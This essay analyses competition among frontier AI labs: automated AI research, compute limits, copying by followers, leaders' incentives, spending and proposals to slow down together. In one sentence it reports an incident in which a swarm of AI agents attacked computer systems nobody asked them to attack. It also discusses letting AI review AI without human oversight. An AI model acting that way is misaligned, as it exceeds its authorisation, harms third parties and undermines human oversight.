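People are one of the slow parts of building better AI. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

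A lab could remove that bottleneck by letting AI check AI, and Anthropic already uses Claude to review changes to its code. But Anthropic's Kaplan wrote in December that labs "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" because researchers are unsure how well they can align AI. A leader that keeps people in charge of important decisions accepts a lower *a* than it could have. A less careful rival might not accept that limit, which is one reason some lab leaders want any slowdown to be joint.

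Experiments are harder to speed up because they need compute. OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research compute on work other than the final training runs. If agents propose ten times as many experiments, the lab still has the same number of chips, so it has to run smaller experiments, run only some of them, or find more compute. Favaro and Clark expect that once AI does all the research, its pace will depend on compute and on how quickly more efficient methods are found.

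In that world the lab with the most compute has the advantage, because it can run the most automated researchers. But this is mostly a fixed advantage, *b*, which produces a stable lead rather than a growing one. The lead would grow only if a better model brought in enough money to keep increasing the leader's share of the world's chips, which depends on how strongly customers favour the best model.

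By contrast, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could still appear.

Research judgement could be that bottleneck. Favaro and Clark consider the objection that choosing which problems to work on matters most, and say it is unclear whether today's training methods can teach an AI to do it. In Anthropic's experiment with weak and strong models, people still chose the problem. Favaro and Clark answer that great new ideas come years apart, while most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which they say Claude already does well. That is a good reason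 to expect faster progress but a weaker reason to expect a growing lead, because rivals can automate the same routine work.

### AI also helps followers copy

Followers often learn from publications or rumours roughly what the leader has done and then only need to make it work, and AI has become very good at similar tasks. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. In 2024 the best systems reproduced about one paper in five, and Anthropic reports that fifteen months later the best systems scored close to the maximum. Reproducing a paper from its code is much easier than reconstructing a secret method, but a lab that can test hundreds of guesses in a week will probably find the right one sooner. So better AI raises *s* as well as *a*, and nobody knows which is rising faster. Amodei described the extreme case to Patel, in which AI that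 can build AI leaves no company with a lasting advantage.

Followers can benefit from AI research tools without having the best model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated publicly available models and found that they were quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research. A follower that is six months behind still has far better research tools than the leader had a year ago.

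The leader's main defence is secrecy. Besides holding some models back, Anthropic has become careful about what it publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Apparently it believes that what it has learned about speeding up research would still be useful to its competitors.

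## Do these statements show what lab leaders believe?

Most of these statements are weak evidence of what the speakers believe, because they usually had something to gain from making them. How labs use their money is somewhat better evidence. It suggests that Amodei is more worried about falling out of a small leading group than hopeful of gaining a permanent lead over every rival.

### What each audience rewards

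A startup raising venture capital benefits from saying that its market will be closed to newcomers, because new competitors would cut into investors' profits. In 2023 Anthropic also benefited because its prediction implied a deadline for investors. The law did little to discourage such a forecast. American fraud rules cover private share sales, but an investor who sues under the main federal rule has to show that the company misled people deliberately or recklessly, which is hard to prove about a vague prediction.

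By 2026 Anthropic had less need to claim that rivals would be shut out of the market. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions the company's boast of a $30 trillion "total addressable market", meaning everything that customers might conceivably spend on products like its own. If customers spent that much each year, a company with 5% of the market would take in $1.5 trillion, so an investor who accepts the $30 trillion figure doesn't need to believe that one company will win the whole market.

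In public interviews, executives also have a legal reason to avoid predicting a monopoly. Having a monopoly is legal in the US, but getting or keeping one by shutting out competitors breaks antitrust law. Opposing lawyers can use an executive's own words as evidence of what he intended. Amodei told Patel, "All my lawyers never want me to say the word 'monopoly'", just before he predicted three or four players. That forecast was legally safer than predicting a monopoly, but it may still be what he thinks, since he gave detailed reasons for it. He also had less need than usual to impress investors, because Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round that week.

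A company has to be more careful in an S-1. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue the company over a material misstatement in its registration document without proving that it meant to deceive them. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many forecasts by companies that are already public, but not statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Courts may still dismiss a suit if the company put specific warnings next to its forecast, so companies include many of them. Nolan counted about 94 pages of warnings in Anthropic's filing of roughly 300 pages.

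A company therefore risks about as little by warning of strong competitors in an S-1 as by promising weak ones in a pitch deck. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic used the filing to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down how dangerous it considers AI. Companies can also make bold claims despite legal liability. SpaceX told investors that only it could soon build data centres in orbit at scale, but attached conditions to the claim.

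Anthropic's three accounts of competition differ roughly as you would expect given these incentives. Their wording is therefore weak evidence of what Amodei believed in 2023 or believes now, though the differences don't prove that any of the accounts was insincere.

### The trillion dollars Amodei did not spend

A lab's compute purchases are stronger evidence of what its leaders believe than their forecasts are, because the lab loses money if it buys too much. In the February 2026 interview, Amodei said Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and was running at about $10 billion a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But he had to order compute for 2027 in advance, and he said he would not order $1 trillion a year's worth, because the company would go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

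Amodei may doubt that the race will be decided once and for all, or he may believe it will but be unable to afford to spend enough to win. When he asked whether $1 trillion a year would bring substantially more than $300 billion, Patel answered, "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is." Amodei conceded some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also argued that each extra dollar spent on research compute adds less than the one before.

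He was giving up a large gain by the standards of this industry. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so 3.3 times as much compute equals about nine months of growth (log 3.3 ÷ log 5 ≈ 0.74 years). No lab has been more than about four months ahead on public scores since January 2025. Anyone who thought that a lead at the right moment would become permanent should strongly want those nine months.

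How much bankruptcy risk a lab should accept depends on what second place is worth. Suppose careful spending gives a lab a 25% chance of winning, and all-out spending gives it a 60% chance if it avoids bankruptcy. If losers get nothing, bankruptcy is no worse than losing, so the lab should spend all-out whenever its chance of staying solvent is above 42% (25 ÷ 60). Now suppose a losing lab that stays solvent still has a business worth 40% of the winner's. Careful spending is then worth 55% of the winner's business on average (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4). All-out spending is worth 76% if the lab stays solvent (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) and nothing if it goes bankrupt, so the lab should spend all-out only if its chance of staying solvent is above 72% (55 ÷ 76).

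With these invented numbers, Amodei's refusal would show that he doubts there will be a single winner only if he put Anthropic's chance of staying solvent between 42% and 72%. He probably put it much lower, since he was already guessing that growth would slow in 2026. In that case, even a firm believer in a single winner would have refused. The money wasn't available either. A trillion dollars was 33 times what Anthropic had just raised and more than two and a half times its $380 billion valuation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*).

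The amount that Amodei did choose to spend is more informative. He said that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players", but still an amount comparable to what the biggest were buying. One would expect that from someone who wants a place among three or four leading labs. Someone who expected the best model to win everything would have more reason to borrow and outspend the others. But Amodei didn't know whether the "country of geniuses" would arrive in mid-2027 or mid-2028, and a lab that expected one decisive year without knowing which might also hold back to stay solvent until then.

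### What the labs have committed since

By November 2026 Anthropic had made commitments of $900.9 billion, almost as much as the $1 trillion that Amodei had refused to spend in a single year, but spread over the years to 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes the total from the 10 November version of the S-1 and includes both purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Anthropic expects about half of it, $451.6 billion, to fall before the end of 2030. That is about $106 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of the annual spending Amodei had refused.

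Anthropic is still taking a large financial risk. It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, slightly more than it would earn in a year at the third quarter's pace. It owes at least $276 billion of the total to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whether or not it uses the computers (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

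These contracts are good evidence that Anthropic expects demand for AI to keep growing. They are much weaker evidence of how many labs it expects to share that demand, because if the market grows enough, they would be profitable even for one of four equal firms.

Anthropic's earlier caution also seems to have cost it money. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term compute. Rijo identifies this as the reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. Amodei had told Patel that he accepted some risk of having more demand than Anthropic could serve. This spending makes his explanation more believable, because he had described the cost in advance and chosen to risk it.

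OpenAI's plans are bolder. In its April 2026 memo to investors, it planned to expand its computing capacity from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to 30 by 2030. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt data centre, the extra capacity would cost about $1.1 trillion to build, although OpenAI's suppliers would pay much of that and recover it through rent. OpenAI was also losing more than it earned in the third quarter. Of the leading labs, it comes closest to spending as though the race will be decided soon. But the plan isn't binding, and the memo was meant to persuade investors. Amodei suggested that some of his rivals were spending without having done the calculations. He didn't name them, but said he had the impression that they "have not written down the spreadsheet".

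Large budgets depend as much on a company's other business as on what its leaders believe about the race. Alphabet, Google's parent company, projected up to $185 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*), and its advertising profits could cover the loss if that spending turned out to be a mistake. Amazon planned to spend $200 billion, yet it has not had the top-scoring model at any time since GPT-4 came out. It rents much of its computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic.

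### Slowing down only together

Lab leaders have used the danger of falling behind to justify staying at the frontier and slowing down only if others do too. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central safety promise, which was not to train a model until it was sure that its safeguards were good enough. Kaplan explained that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop alone while its competitors pressed ahead (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). According to the newsletter Memorandum, the new policy requires a pause only if Anthropic leads the frontier and the risk of catastrophe is material.

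Amodei has given a different reason. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as saying that if Anthropic sits on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing ..."

Kaplan argues that stopping alone is useless, and his argument holds even if Anthropic could easily catch up a year later. Amodei argues that stopping alone is ruinous, which is true only if falling behind is hard to reverse. That condition is close to the stronger form of claim (b), in which established labs that drop out of the leading group can't return. Google and Meta have both recovered from weak models, but they had other sources of income. Anthropic had less money in reserve in February than it has now. By October it had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, so it could probably survive a pause of some months.

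New shareholders also could not easily force Anthropic to race. Anthropic told them on the first pages of its S-1 that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance their financial interests against the public's, and that a single share controlled by its founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

Neither argument is consistent with a lead that rivals can't close, because a lab with such a lead could stop for six months and still be first. Anthropic's unwillingness to stop unilaterally suggests that it thinks it could easily lose its position.

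Anthropic's condition for a pause, set out in Favaro and Clark's June essay, was that several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, "agree to stop under the same conditions". In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. The signers included Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

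Amodei then took up the phrase. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. By "pacing" he means that labs take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, without halting training altogether. He proposed three steps:

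1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination in the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back products may be breaking antitrust law. Antitrust law thus gives lab leaders a reason, or an excuse, not to slow down together, in addition to a reason not to talk about monopoly.

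Three other leaders, Musk, Altman and Hassabis, endorsed the essay within nine hours of its appearance on 12 September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also suggested in an interview that leading labs were discussing collective action (Umoh, 2026, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*).

Amodei (2026) defends staying at the frontier in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that a safety practice is workable and competitors copy it to avoid losing recruits and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He thinks this influence is stronger if Anthropic leads, but he concedes that it also works from behind and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". These admissions deserve some weight because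 they weaken his own case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes from them that Anthropic's racing pushes others to race too, and that it could set an example from second place. The "Race to the Top" argument gives Anthropic a good reason to stay close to the front, but a much weaker reason to be first.

### Would a slowdown favour whoever leads?

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, has long accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or wanting rules that protect it from competitors. On 12 September he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Others suspected a sales pitch. Albergotti (2026) argued in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*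 that spending billions to build the biggest models may not be the best way to attract investors.

Whether a slowdown helps the leading lab depends on how the slowdown is designed. Suppose one lab is four months ahead of another. If both stop work for a year, the first is still four months ahead at the end and has sold the better model throughout. If instead no lab may go beyond a certain level of capability until safety research catches up, the first lab has to wait at the limit, and the second reaches it four months later. Amodei's proposal to limit the rate of progress is closer to the first design if the limit applies equally to every lab, and closer to the second if it applies only to the most advanced labs.

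On 12 September, Anthropic had the most revenue, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had held the top score on Epoch AI's index for nine days. Musk's lab was well behind both. Anthropic's rivals endorsed the plan the same day, which they had little reason to do if it would only have locked in Anthropic's position. Their support is weaker evidence against Sacks' charge, because costly rules could protect all the established labs from newcomers.

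Anthropic rejects the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei points out that it accepted outside evaluators without waiting for others, and those evaluators have since started work. He also writes that it has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is true in some cases but not in others. In the first essay, Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Competitors need that reassurance before they will join, but it also makes critics suspicious.

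Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group, thinks Amodei wants to slow down too little. Amodei would limit any slowdown among democracies to the length of the American lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than that lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed, he, like Amodei, would not let China win a race to superintelligence, so they disagree mainly about what to try first.

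### Could the belief make itself true?

If investors think only the leading labs will survive, they may fund only those labs, and other labs could then fail even if their research is good. Amodei described part of this mechanism to Patel when he said labs without revenue would be unable to raise money or make compute deals.

Anthropic's fundraising is the best documented example of money following a perceived winner. In February 2026 it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. By May it had passed OpenAI in business customers, according to Ramp's data, and had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. But belief in a winner is self-fulfilling only if the money then produces a lead, and Anthropic had spent little of it by October. Holding the cash may still have helped, since suppliers are presumably more willing to sign long contracts with a customer that can pay.

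Inflection and Adept, which dropped out of the race, are possible examples on the losing side too, though nobody has shown that investors had given up on them. In 2024, OpenAI asked its investors not to fund five of its competitors, but failed to steer money away from them.

The belief that one lab will take the whole market can also make that outcome less likely by drawing in well-funded rivals. OpenAI is the clearest example. Musk helped found it because he feared that Google would have the most powerful AI to itself. Fear of Google's lead also shaped OpenAI's plan to raise far more money, and OpenAI later overtook Google.

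Anthropic's deck may also have helped erode OpenAI's lead. Anthropic was behind when it used the deck to raise money, predicting that companies that fell behind would be unable to catch up. Three years later, it had more revenue than OpenAI. No investor has publicly said they invested because of that prediction. It is also unclear whether Google's plan to raise $80 billion was a response to Anthropic's lead. Axios cited the plan as a reason that lead might be fleeting, but didn't claim that Google was reacting to it.

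Both effects can happen at once. A lab that investors already see as a contender can use the fear of falling behind to raise more money, while a lab they don't take seriously raises less. The belief would then help keep newcomers out of the leading group, as in claim (b), and make it harder for any one member to pull ahead of the others.
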